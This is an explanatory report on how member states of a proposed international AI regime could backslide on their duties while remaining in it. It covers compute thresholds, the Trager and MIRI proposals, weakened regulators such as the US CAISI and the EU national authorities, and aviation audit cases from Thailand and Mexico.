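# How Members of an International AI Regime Could Stop Meeting Their Obligations Without Leaving It

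## What members would owe, and what counts as backsliding

An international AI regime is an arrangement in which states accept common rules for developing artificial intelligence and some way of checking that each state follows them. Civil aviation, shipping and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, has none yet, although researchers and governments have been proposing designs since at least 2023.

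A member backslides when it has met its obligations in the past but now meets them less fully, while remaining in the regime and saying that it complies. For example, it may go on filing its reports while doing less and less of what it promised. Open defection is different because the government announces that it is leaving or admits that it no longer intends to follow the rules.

Backsliding in an AI regime could take at least five forms. The national regulator that carries out a member's duties could lose its staff, powers or independence. Licensing could come to serve the firms that hold the licences. Firms could report a shrinking share of the computing work that the rules cover. A firm or a ministry could train a large model in secret. Or a government could keep the rules in law but decline to apply them to its own companies. No such regime has ever operated, so any claim about these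 forms is an inference from the text of proposals or from what happened in older regimes.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The newest intergovernmental body for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The number later rose to 38. In November, China became the first of them to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*), and Russia accepted it the same month. It is less clear whether the agreement is already in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the day it takes effect, but gives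 the same date for Russia's decree of acceptance, so the date may apply only to the decree.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in post-Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO's leadership and governance were still unsettled in August. A government could take part in all three functions without employing an inspector or rejecting any firm's application. On these accounts, WAICO members would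 have very few obligations that they could stop meeting.

The other recent initiative, from France, is the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which a group of governments and companies announced on 9 November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral; Global News adds Japan. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. Governments and companies together agreed to work towards a common framework for managing risk and a public store of non-sensitive risk assessments. All these commitments are voluntary, and Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* that the French presidency's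 announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that the call would never work without regulators to follow it up.

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a request that UN member states explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, so that others can check whether a state is complying. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times), the statement creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the endorsers. The declaration from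 February's AI summit in New Delhi calls for further cooperation around seven broad themes (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

No agreement among the leading AI powers obliges any of them to license a laboratory, count its chips or admit an inspector. The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not require licenses for frontier models or limit their size. The European Union's AI Act goes much further, but it is the law of a single union, and the European Commission, not the member states, supervises the largest general-purpose models.

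### Compute and thresholds

Two proposals for a binding regime describe such duties in some detail, and both rely on compute, the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. People write the totals for large models as powers of ten: 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

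A compute threshold is a point on this scale. Above it, a developer must report a training run, obtain a licence for it, or refrain from it, depending on the regime. Regulators can set a similar threshold for hardware, so that the owner of a large enough cluster of chips has duties whatever the cluster is doing. To do this, they need a way to add up chips of different makes and generations. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with twice the capacity counts as two.

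An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that, which is a plausible assumption, a single chip would need almost 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand chips would need about a month. Sixteen chips could reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore concerns large data centres, while one of 10²² would also cover equipment that a university department might own.

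Compute measures the size of an effort but is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. It is useful to a regime because outsiders can check it. Chips are physical objects, few companies make them, and running thousands of them takes a building and a lot of electricity.

### Two proposed regimes

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms. Its auditors would check whether a state had adopted the international standards into law and had the capacity to enforce them, and the national regulator would deal with the companies. The model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well each state oversees its own aviation. The paper favours this arrangement over direct international inspection of firms because states with leading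 laboratories worry that foreign inspectors would take secrets, and because a domestic regulator can react faster when a firm breaks a rule.

Certification would be enforced through trade. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and every government would prefer that another one did it. If the restrictions are already in domestic law, they apply by default, and a government has to act to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

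This design requires a member to regulate its own firms and to keep its market closed to AI products from states that fail to regulate theirs. Neglecting either duty would count as backsliding. A government that supervised its laboratories perfectly would still be in breach if it let its customs service stop checking where AI products came from.

The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose staff believe that artificial superintelligence, if built soon, would probably kill everybody. Its 2025 draft agreement is meant to halt development until it can proceed safely. Members would bring as many existing AI chips as possible under monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to declared data centres, perhaps using cameras and spot checks that count components at each stage of production, and then verify how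 the chips were used. Owners could keep running today's models on monitored chips. The draft also restricts research that would make AI systems more capable or more efficient, and foreign auditors placed inside the companies could help check compliance. MIRI's team says it does not yet have a workable definition of the research it wants to restrict.

The two designs turn into duties for a member roughly as follows.

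| Duty | Trager and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Run a regulator | A domestic authority sets rules for AI firms and enforces them; the IAIO audits its capacity to do so | By implication, an authority able to find chips and compel their owners to declare them |
| License | Licences for frontier models (for example above 10²⁴ FLOP), for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Inspectors compare the code of larger training runs with a list of approved methods |
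| Report compute | Data centres account for every such chip they buy and report customers who train frontier models | Developers report training above 10²² FLOP, with all the code |
| Admit inspectors | Auditors of the state's own system; monitoring of firms as a service for states that want it | Inspectors at data centres and chip factories, and possibly auditors inside AI companies |
| Punish violators | Penalties and loss of licence for firms; trade restrictions against uncertified states | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and in the extreme the destruction of AI infrastructure |

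The entry on MIRI's regulator is an inference. MIRI's team writes mostly about what inspectors would verify and much less about the domestic office that any real version of the proposal would need to send the letters, keep the registers and take uncooperative firms to court.

### Three tests

A member of either regime has backslid if it once complied, now complies less because of its own acts or omissions, and still claims to comply. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

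Showing that a member has backslid requires a record of where it started. This record, the accession baseline, covers the member's laws, staff, budgets and reporting on the day it joined. It has to be written at the time, because a government reconstructing it five years later has an incentive to understate its starting point. An IAIO audit for a first certificate could also serve as this record.

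The record's contents matter as much as its existence. A state can pass the required law and set up the required agency without any of the conduct they are meant to produce. This is paper compliance, and it can be there from the first day. An auditor who reads only statutes will certify the state, and when someone later examines its conduct, it will seem to have backslid even though its compliance has not declined.

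The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives each country two sets of ratings. Technical compliance ratings cover whether its laws and institutions match FATF's 40 recommendations, and effectiveness ratings cover 11 outcomes. A country can do well on the first and badly on the second. In its 2022 review of effectiveness and compliance, FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still had substantial difficulty taking effective action. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO assess outcomes in a similar way. The baseline for judging backsliding should record both law and practice, for example the text of the licensing law and the number of licence applications the regulator examined and refused.

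The definition of backsliding should include the state's claim that it still complies, because that claim makes backsliding harder to deal with than defection. Other members can respond to a state that admits it has stopped complying, but they must first prove their case against one that says nothing has changed. The claim is also the easiest part of the definition to establish if members must file regular declarations.

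### Five hard cases

A state that joins, enjoys the benefits of certification and never does what it promised is in breach, possibly a worse breach than gradual decline, but it has not backslid, because it never complied. The distinction matters in practice because a proper entrance examination can catch a state that never complied, but not a member that complied when it joined and stopped later. A harder case is a state that joins with a grace period of, say, three years to set up its regulator. During those years it owes only progress, so if it stops making any while reporting that all is well, it has backslid on that interim duty even though it never had a working regulator.

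A government in financial trouble might cut every agency's budget by a fifth, including the AI regulator's, without meaning to weaken the regulator. Whether this counts as backsliding depends on what happens to the member's duties, because the definition contains no test of motive. If the regulator used to inspect every licensed data centre once a year and now inspects half of them, the member complies less because of something its government did, and it has backslid provided it still claims to comply. If the regulator gets the same work done with fewer people, the member has not backslid, and the smaller budget is only a warning sign. (Scholars who study rule-of-law backsliding within democracies usually use the word more narrowly, requiring deliberate action by the government.) If the money disappears because of a war or an earthquake, it is hard to call the decline the state's own act.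 Most real budget cuts fall somewhere between a free choice and a disaster, and members would have to argue about them.

Members can also agree to postpone a duty, as the European Union did in 2026. The AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Member states that did not enforce those duties in August were not backsliding, because backsliding is measured against the obligations in force, and the members had changed these by the agreed procedure.

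Under this definition, a majority of reluctant members could vote to weaken the rules without the vote counting as backsliding. That is a fair objection, but unlike backsliding, an open vote leaves a date, a text and a list of who voted for it, and the two call for different remedies. It seems better to track how demanding the rules are separately from how well each member keeps them. A member that had stopped preparing months before the vote, while assuring the others that it was on schedule, would still be open to the charge of backsliding for those months.

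A rule can also lose effect because the world changes while its text stays the same, which political scientists call drift. Suppose a state's law still requires a licence for training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as it did on accession, but developers have learned to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. Models as capable as those the law was meant to cover now fall below the threshold. Whether this amounts to backsliding depends on what the member promised. If it promised to enforce a fixed number, it is keeping its word and the fault lies in the agreement. If it promised to follow an international standard that the IAIO revises, then keeping the old number in its law is an omission, and it complies less each time the standard moves. Trager and colleagues expect that their threshold would need adjusting over time, partly for this reason. Staffing can drift in the same way. Twenty inspectors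 may be enough for ten licensed projects but far too few for a hundred, and if the duty is to examine every project, a government that keeps the number at twenty is falling behind on it.

The last case is a state that announces it is suspending its participation. This is open defection, at least on the duties it suspends, because the state no longer claims to comply with them. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its treaty with the United States on strategic nuclear weapons, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on numbers. It was openly refusing inspections and data exchange while still claiming to respect the limits, and the United States had lost the inspections that would have helped to test that claim. A member of an AI regime could similarly expel the inspectors and go on declaring that no training run on its territory exceeds the threshold. Because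 a government can openly defect on one duty while backsliding on another, it makes sense to apply the tests to each duty separately rather than to the state as a whole. A suspension that the agreement itself allows, for instance under an emergency clause, is neither open defection nor backsliding.

### Why states fall short

Once a decline is established, how the other members should respond depends on why it happened. Scholars of international law and politics have disagreed about this since the 1990s, starting with two articles.

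In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observe that states mostly keep their treaties, for several reasons. Governments negotiate treaties and can refuse to sign, so the terms usually suit them; deciding afresh each time whether to comply takes effort; and officials generally accept that promises bind. The paper concludes that deliberate cheating is rare and that most failures have other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so a state may sincerely believe it is complying. Many states lack the money, staff or control over private firms that a treaty presupposes. Treaties that aim to change an industry take years to work, and compliance will often fall short in the meantime. On this view, sanctions are mostly a waste of effort, and a regime does better with clear rules, transparency, help in building capacity and procedures for settling disputes.

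George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is high and punishment rare, but dispute that this shows punishment is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define the depth of cooperation as the distance between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. Members have little reason to break a shallow agreement. As agreements get deeper, members gain more from quietly breaking them, so it takes more punishment to keep them complying.

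The core of this argument can be simplified to an inequality, with a term added for detection. Let *G* be what a member gains by neglecting a duty, *p* the probability that the others find out, and *L* the loss they would then impose. A member motivated only by self-interest meets the duty only as long as *p* × *L* is at least as large as *G*. Deeper commitments raise *G*, weak verification lowers *p*, and members' reluctance to punish their trading partners lowers *L*. Chayes and Chayes would answer that self-interest is never a member's only motive, and that *G* is usually small because the state agreed to the terms. The main question is whether a particular duty requires a state to give up something it badly wants.

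The existing AI texts tell us very little about whether states would keep deeper commitments. WAICO and the Paris call are about as shallow as agreements get, and even if every signatory honours them for ten years, it will not follow that the same governments would honour a cap on training. A licensing regime like the one Trager and colleagues propose would be of middling depth, since they expect the leading AI states to adopt some form of domestic licensing and liability anyway. MIRI's agreement would be extremely deep, because it would require states to give up what many of them regard as the most valuable technology of the century. MIRI replies that leaders who understood the danger would no longer want the technology and would enforce the ban severely. That may be true when the agreement is signed, but the regime would depend on that conviction lasting. A later government that only half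 believed in the danger would have every reason to remain a member and do less.

Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), pooled studies of treaties across many fields and found that those on trade and finance did produce their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that had the potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. Trager and colleagues cite the study in support of tying certification to market access. The evidence favours Downs and his co-authors, though not decisively, because treaties on trade and finance differ from human rights treaties in many ways besides enforcement, and states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply.

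For AI, both explanations are probably true of different members. A small state that signs up with three civil servants and no data-centre expertise fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation, especially since the definitions it would have to apply are ambiguous. A state that is home to a leading laboratory has the expertise, so the inequality matters more there. If inspections fell by half in both countries, an outsider could not tell from that figure alone which explanation applied to which country. Offering help is one way to find out. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could monitor firms directly for states that want the service, and a government that is short of inspectors has good reason to accept. A government that refuses can no longer blame a shortage of staff, though its reason may be to protect trade secrets.

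## A national regulator that loses staff, powers or independence

A government can usually weaken its AI regulator without repealing the law that created it. The law sets out what the regulator may do, but how much it does depends on money, staff and permissions that ministers decide on from year to year. Most of these decisions look routine, but together they can leave a member with the same law it had when it joined the regime and little capacity to enforce it.

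### How to empty a regulator

The most direct way to weaken a regulator is to cut its budget. Parliaments usually set the budget every year, so a cut needs no change to the founding law, and a level budget amounts to a cut when the number of models doubles. Managers tend to protect salaries and cut what they can postpone, such as visits to data centres, outside experts and the computing time that serious testing requires. The regulator then keeps about as many staff as before, but they inspect and test less.

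A regulator can lose technical staff even when its budget is healthy, because AI companies want to hire the same people who can evaluate a frontier model. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the problem in September 2025 at the European Commission office that supervises the largest models. The office was growing, with more than 125 staff and plans to recruit another 35. But it was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical workers at the leading companies can earn seven-figure packages. It had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The article describes no attempt to weaken the office.

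Leaving a post vacant is easier still, because it requires no action. An acting head often has another job and can be replaced at any moment, and so is poorly placed to refuse a licence to a large company. Vacancies can also halt the work of a commission that decides by vote. The US Federal Election Commission kept its legal powers but could not vote on enforcement cases for most of the period between September 2019 and December 2020, because it lacked a quorum.

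Appointments are harder to judge. A government may choose a head who thinks the rules are unnecessary and so uses the same powers less. It is usually entitled to do so, and voters may have wanted this. The common safeguard is a fixed term with protection against dismissal, which at least makes a government wait before it can install its own choice.

An evaluator also needs access to the model and to the developer's training and testing records. A legislature can take away the regulator's power to demand these, but other states would notice. A minister can get a similar result by insisting on approving every demand, or the regulator can stop fining firms that answer late. Where access rests on a voluntary agreement, it can shrink without any government action, because companies can submit fewer models or submit them later.

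A government can also move the regulator's work into a ministry. The evaluators may keep their jobs, but someone responsible for economic growth or diplomacy decides which findings to publish and which firms to investigate. There are good reasons for this, since ministers easily ignore a small agency at the edge of government and may listen more to evaluators in their own ministry.

### Forty evaluators, then ten

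Suppose a member joins the regime with 40 evaluators, and developers on its territory produce 20 models a year that need evaluation. Each model gets 40 ÷ 20 = 2 staff-years. Some years later, 10 evaluators remain and developers produce 40 such models a year, so each model gets 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 staff-years. Staff time per model has fallen to one-eighth of its original level without any change in the law.

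The loss of 30 evaluators accounts for a factor of four, and the doubling of models for a factor of two. If a government promised to examine every model to a given standard, the effect of the doubling is drift that it could have prevented by hiring. It might still deny responsibility, since it never asked developers to produce more models.

A member whose regulator loses staff could truthfully declare, both before and after the loss, that it had evaluated every model. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes at least one staff-year and the regulator has ten evaluators left for forty models. In a year, they could evaluate ten models thoroughly and skip the other thirty, or evaluate all forty superficially. A regulator under pressure has a reason to choose superficial evaluations, because the member could then declare that it had evaluated every model instead of reporting that it had missed thirty.

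Staff numbers can understate a regulator's capacity because software does a growing share of testing. A government could argue that ten well-equipped evaluators now match the forty it had in the year of accession. Even if they did, developers now produce twice as many models, so each model would get only half the scrutiny that models got then, and more capable models need testing for more things. International auditors could measure capacity better by giving the regulator a model with known faults, counting how many it finds, and repeating the test every few years, though no AI regime does this yet.

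### What AI regulators look like now

Most of the AI bodies that governments have set up so far have few powers to lose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil, with data up to 30 July 2026. It excludes the United States and China, and none of the 20 jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. The paper identifies 144 ministries, regulators and other bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created only 31 of these specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

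Schwab and colleagues class nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators. Five of them, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes that study or test AI systems, have no enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no statutory mandate, can test only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot make a developer change anything. Elsewhere, firms are usually responsible for checking their own systems. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 refer to self-assessment.

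They coded what legal texts say, which can understate how much influence an official has. A Japanese expert told them that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and an expert on the Emirates said that a bank ignoring the central bank's non-binding note on AI would risk its licence. Some of the bodies without formal powers probably do get firms to comply. But a government could easily let this influence weaken, because it depends on the standing of particular officials and on what firms believe will happen if they refuse.

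None of the five institutes has backslid, because they began without enforcement powers and their governments had not promised any other state to create something stronger. If these countries joined a licensing regime and kept their institutes as they are, they would fail to comply from the first day.

### The American institute

In the United States, a series of executive decisions has changed a government evaluator's name, tasks and leadership without an act of Congress. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute tested advanced models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was still to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it was also to assess rival countries' AI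 systems and guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change by saying that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the centre should help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

The centre has since lost two directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director while keeping his own job. He still held both jobs in November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. By then the centre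 had lost staff and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had been asking why since August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to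 be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

The American case combines a small budget, staff departures, a vacancy at the top and a partial transfer to the centre of government. It is still not backsliding in the sense used here, because no treaty obliges the United States to evaluate AI models, its cooperation with other countries' institutes was voluntary, and the evaluation centre never had enforcement powers. If the United States had promised other states an evaluator that publishes its findings, they could now complain that the reports were missing.

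Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A committee approved it in June. The law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish the centre, but it would not by itself fill the director's post, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

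### Europe's missing authorities

The EU's AI Act required each member state to designate at least two kinds of national authority by 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, and a market surveillance authority polices systems already on sale.

Most states missed the deadline. A month after it, the Commission's official list showed regulators for seven of the 27 states, as ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported. According to the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu, by June 2026 nine states had designated both authorities, 12 had done so only in part and six had designated neither. In November six states (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) still had no authority, and ten more had taken only provisional decisions, according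 to Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico. That means 11 states had finished by then, 15 months after the deadline. These counts measure slightly different things, but each shows a majority of states behind.

Many of these states seem more likely to be slow than unwilling, because the tracker's middle group includes some whose bills are still pending. Governments also had to choose what kind of regulator to use. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* found that most were dividing the work among existing data protection offices, financial supervisors and sector regulators. Poland had decided to create a new institution to do all of it, which may be the stronger arrangement but takes longer to set up.

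A state that has never named an authority is in breach of EU law but has not backslid, since it never complied. Meeting the deadline doesn't prove much either, because a government could quickly add AI to an existing office's duties without giving it any engineers and still appear as compliant in all of these counts.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the states in breach. The Commission has done so over a similar failure in another field, sending Bulgaria and Austria, two of the six, reasoned opinions for not naming an authority under the EU's methane rules, according to the Brussels Times' *EU challenges 16 Member States over stalled energy charter withdrawals*. A reasoned opinion is the last formal step before the Commission can take a state to the EU's highest court. The Commission has also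 faced criticism over its own resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 people on 2 August 2026, when the Commission was due to gain the power to demand access to frontier models, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### What aviation audits measure

No state has yet lost a certificate because its AI regulator was too weak, but something close to this has happened repeatedly in aviation. Auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), on which Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal, ask a long list of questions about a state's laws, how its regulator is organised, its technical staff, its licensing, its inspections and how it deals with the problems it finds. The state's "effective implementation" score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

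Serious failures lead to a "significant safety concern". JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015) quotes ICAO's explanation that this means the state is not supervising airlines and aircraft well enough, not necessarily that any particular one is unsafe. If the state does not deal with the concern in time, ICAO marks the country with a red flag on its public website.

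The United States runs its own programme alongside ICAO's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States meet ICAO standards. A country is in Category 1 if its regulator meets them and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA (2015) defined Category 2 as meaning that the country either lacks the necessary laws or has a regulator that is deficient in areas such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspection procedures. A Category 2 rating leads to restrictions on the country's airlines.

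### Thailand, 2015

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. Ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country satisfied 21 of the 100 criteria inspected, with problems in licensing and training staff, checking that aircraft were airworthy and certifying airlines. The audit produced 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). Thailand had 90 days to respond. ICAO rejected its first plan, reportedly because it allowed two years to correct the problems, and red-flagged the country on 18 June.

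Payload Asia's *FAA completes Thai audit, cites 3 problems* (2015) reports the main criticisms made by an FAA team that visited in July, as passed on by the Thai transport minister. The aviation department had too few qualified people to inspect airlines, it lacked staff qualified for the aircraft in use, and its manual was incomplete, possibly also for lack of staff. An official told reporters that by December the department had 49 of the 86 inspectors it needed to check the country's passenger jets (50 Sky Shades, *Thailand adds airline inspectors as it braces for Europe outcome*). Critics also blamed frequent changes of government, complacency and corruption. Industry workers alleged on pilots' forums that airlines bribed inspectors, which would be capture rather than a shortage of staff.

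The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015. Thai airlines could keep their existing American services but could not open new ones. This had little effect on them at the time, because Thai Airways had dropped its last route to the United States in October, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. The ICAO audit did more harm. It stopped Thai Airways from expanding while the airline was restructuring, according to Payload Asia, and Thai officials worried that the European Union would also put their airlines on its safety list.

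Thailand first restructured its regulator. The old department had both run airports and regulated aviation. On 1 October 2015 the government gave regulation to a new Civil Aviation Authority, airports to a separate department, and accident investigation and rescue to the transport ministry's central office. The technical arm of Britain's aviation regulator began assisting the new authority in April 2016, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). Japanese officials helped with audit methods, and French officials helped train inspectors.

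The authority also made the country's international airlines reapply for their operating certificates. Bangkok Airways got the first new one in February 2017. Nine airlines had one by 1 September, when any airline without one had to stop flying abroad (Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, *How Thailand lifts the red flag status*, 2017). ICAO auditors spent a week in Thailand later that month, partly at the authority and partly at newly certified airlines, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October. By 2019 Thailand's implementation score had risen to 65.07 per cent, but its answers to more than a third of the questions were still unsatisfactory. The FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until 2025.

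Thailand's 2015 audit results alone cannot show whether its oversight had declined or had never been good. Establishing a decline would require comparing them with an earlier audit.

### Mexico, 2021–2023

Mexico is the clearer case of decline, because it has lost its Category 1 rating twice. After a downgrade around 2010, it recovered the rating in about four months, according to NBAA, an American business aviation association. When the FAA downgraded it again in May 2021, the Mexican transport ministry, which includes the aviation regulator, promised to recover the rating within four months, but the recovery took 28 months.

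During that time Mexican airlines could not add American routes or flights or move existing ones to larger aircraft, as Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* explains. American airlines could not sell tickets under their own names on Mexican flights, and some Mexican charter operators could not fly to the United States at all. The three main Mexican airlines' share of traffic between the two countries fell from about 32 per cent before the downgrade to about 27 per cent in the first half of 2023, according to calculations by Argus. In *Mexico's Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, Holmes (2023), an investment manager, put the industry's losses at more than $1 billion. He did not explain the figure, so the loss of market share is better evidence.

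The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times under technical assistance agreements and restored the rating on 14 September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The ministry expected about 50 new routes to follow soon. Mexico News Daily's *AMLO* reported that President López Obrador said Mexico had met all the safety requirements and also called the decision a sign of very good relations with Washington. When one government rates another, people are likely to see the rating as a sign of political relations, whether or not that is fair.

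In both countries the regulator recovered after a penalty and expert help arrived together, so these cases cannot show whether states need punishment or assistance. Thailand's case suggests that the penalty does more to make repair urgent, while the help does more to make it possible. The most transferable feature for AI is that the penalty affects companies. A downgrade costs airlines business, which gives them a reason to want a competent regulator at home, and certification tied to market access could give AI companies the same reason. It would work less well against the United States, because it is home to several of the leading AI companies and is one of the markets that others most want to enter.

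### The traces it leaves

Most evidence that a regulator has been weakened is in ordinary administrative records, which makes the weakening easier to detect than a secret training run. Budgets are usually public, but auditors would need to adjust them for inflation and divide them by the number of models or data centres under supervision, because in the example above an unchanged budget would have bought half as much scrutiny per model. They would also need to check whether the money was spent on evaluators or on something else, such as a new building.

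The length of vacancies matters more than their number. Every agency has unfilled posts, but a safety unit without a head for a year, or a regulator with an acting director for two, suggests that the work is a low priority. Headcounts can mislead when lawyers replace engineers, so the accession baseline should record staff by skill. Thailand's count of 49 inspectors was useful because it could be compared with an earlier estimate that the job required 86.

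A regulator can keep up its inspection count by making each inspection shorter. Hours per inspection, the share of visits without notice, the number of demands for information and the number of refused licences are harder to inflate. A regulator that has found nothing wrong for three years may supervise excellent firms, or it may have stopped looking, in which case it would also be less likely to find a hidden training run. A sudden end to published reports, as in the United States, is a warning sign that outsiders can see without sending inspectors.

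Audit scores combine most of this information and allow comparison between countries, but they arrive late. Thailand's red flag appeared five months after the audit, and the shortage of inspectors must have been growing for some time before that. Scores are also less useful when the findings behind them aren't published. ICAO published its concerns about Thailand, but the FAA never publicly detailed the deficiencies that led it to downgrade Mexico, so other governments could see that Mexico's regulator had weakened but not how.

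## Licensing that comes to serve the firms it licenses

A regulator can keep its money, staff and legal powers and still fail if it uses them to give licensed firms the decisions they want. Political scientists call this capture. It would be harder to spot than understaffing, because the regulator would go on issuing licences, often after long and expensive tests. AI regulation is also prone to capture because there are few developers, they know far more than the officials who judge them, and the technology changes quickly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, links these conditions to a higher risk of capture.

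### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A single bad decision, or a rule that happens to suit the industry, does not meet this definition. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

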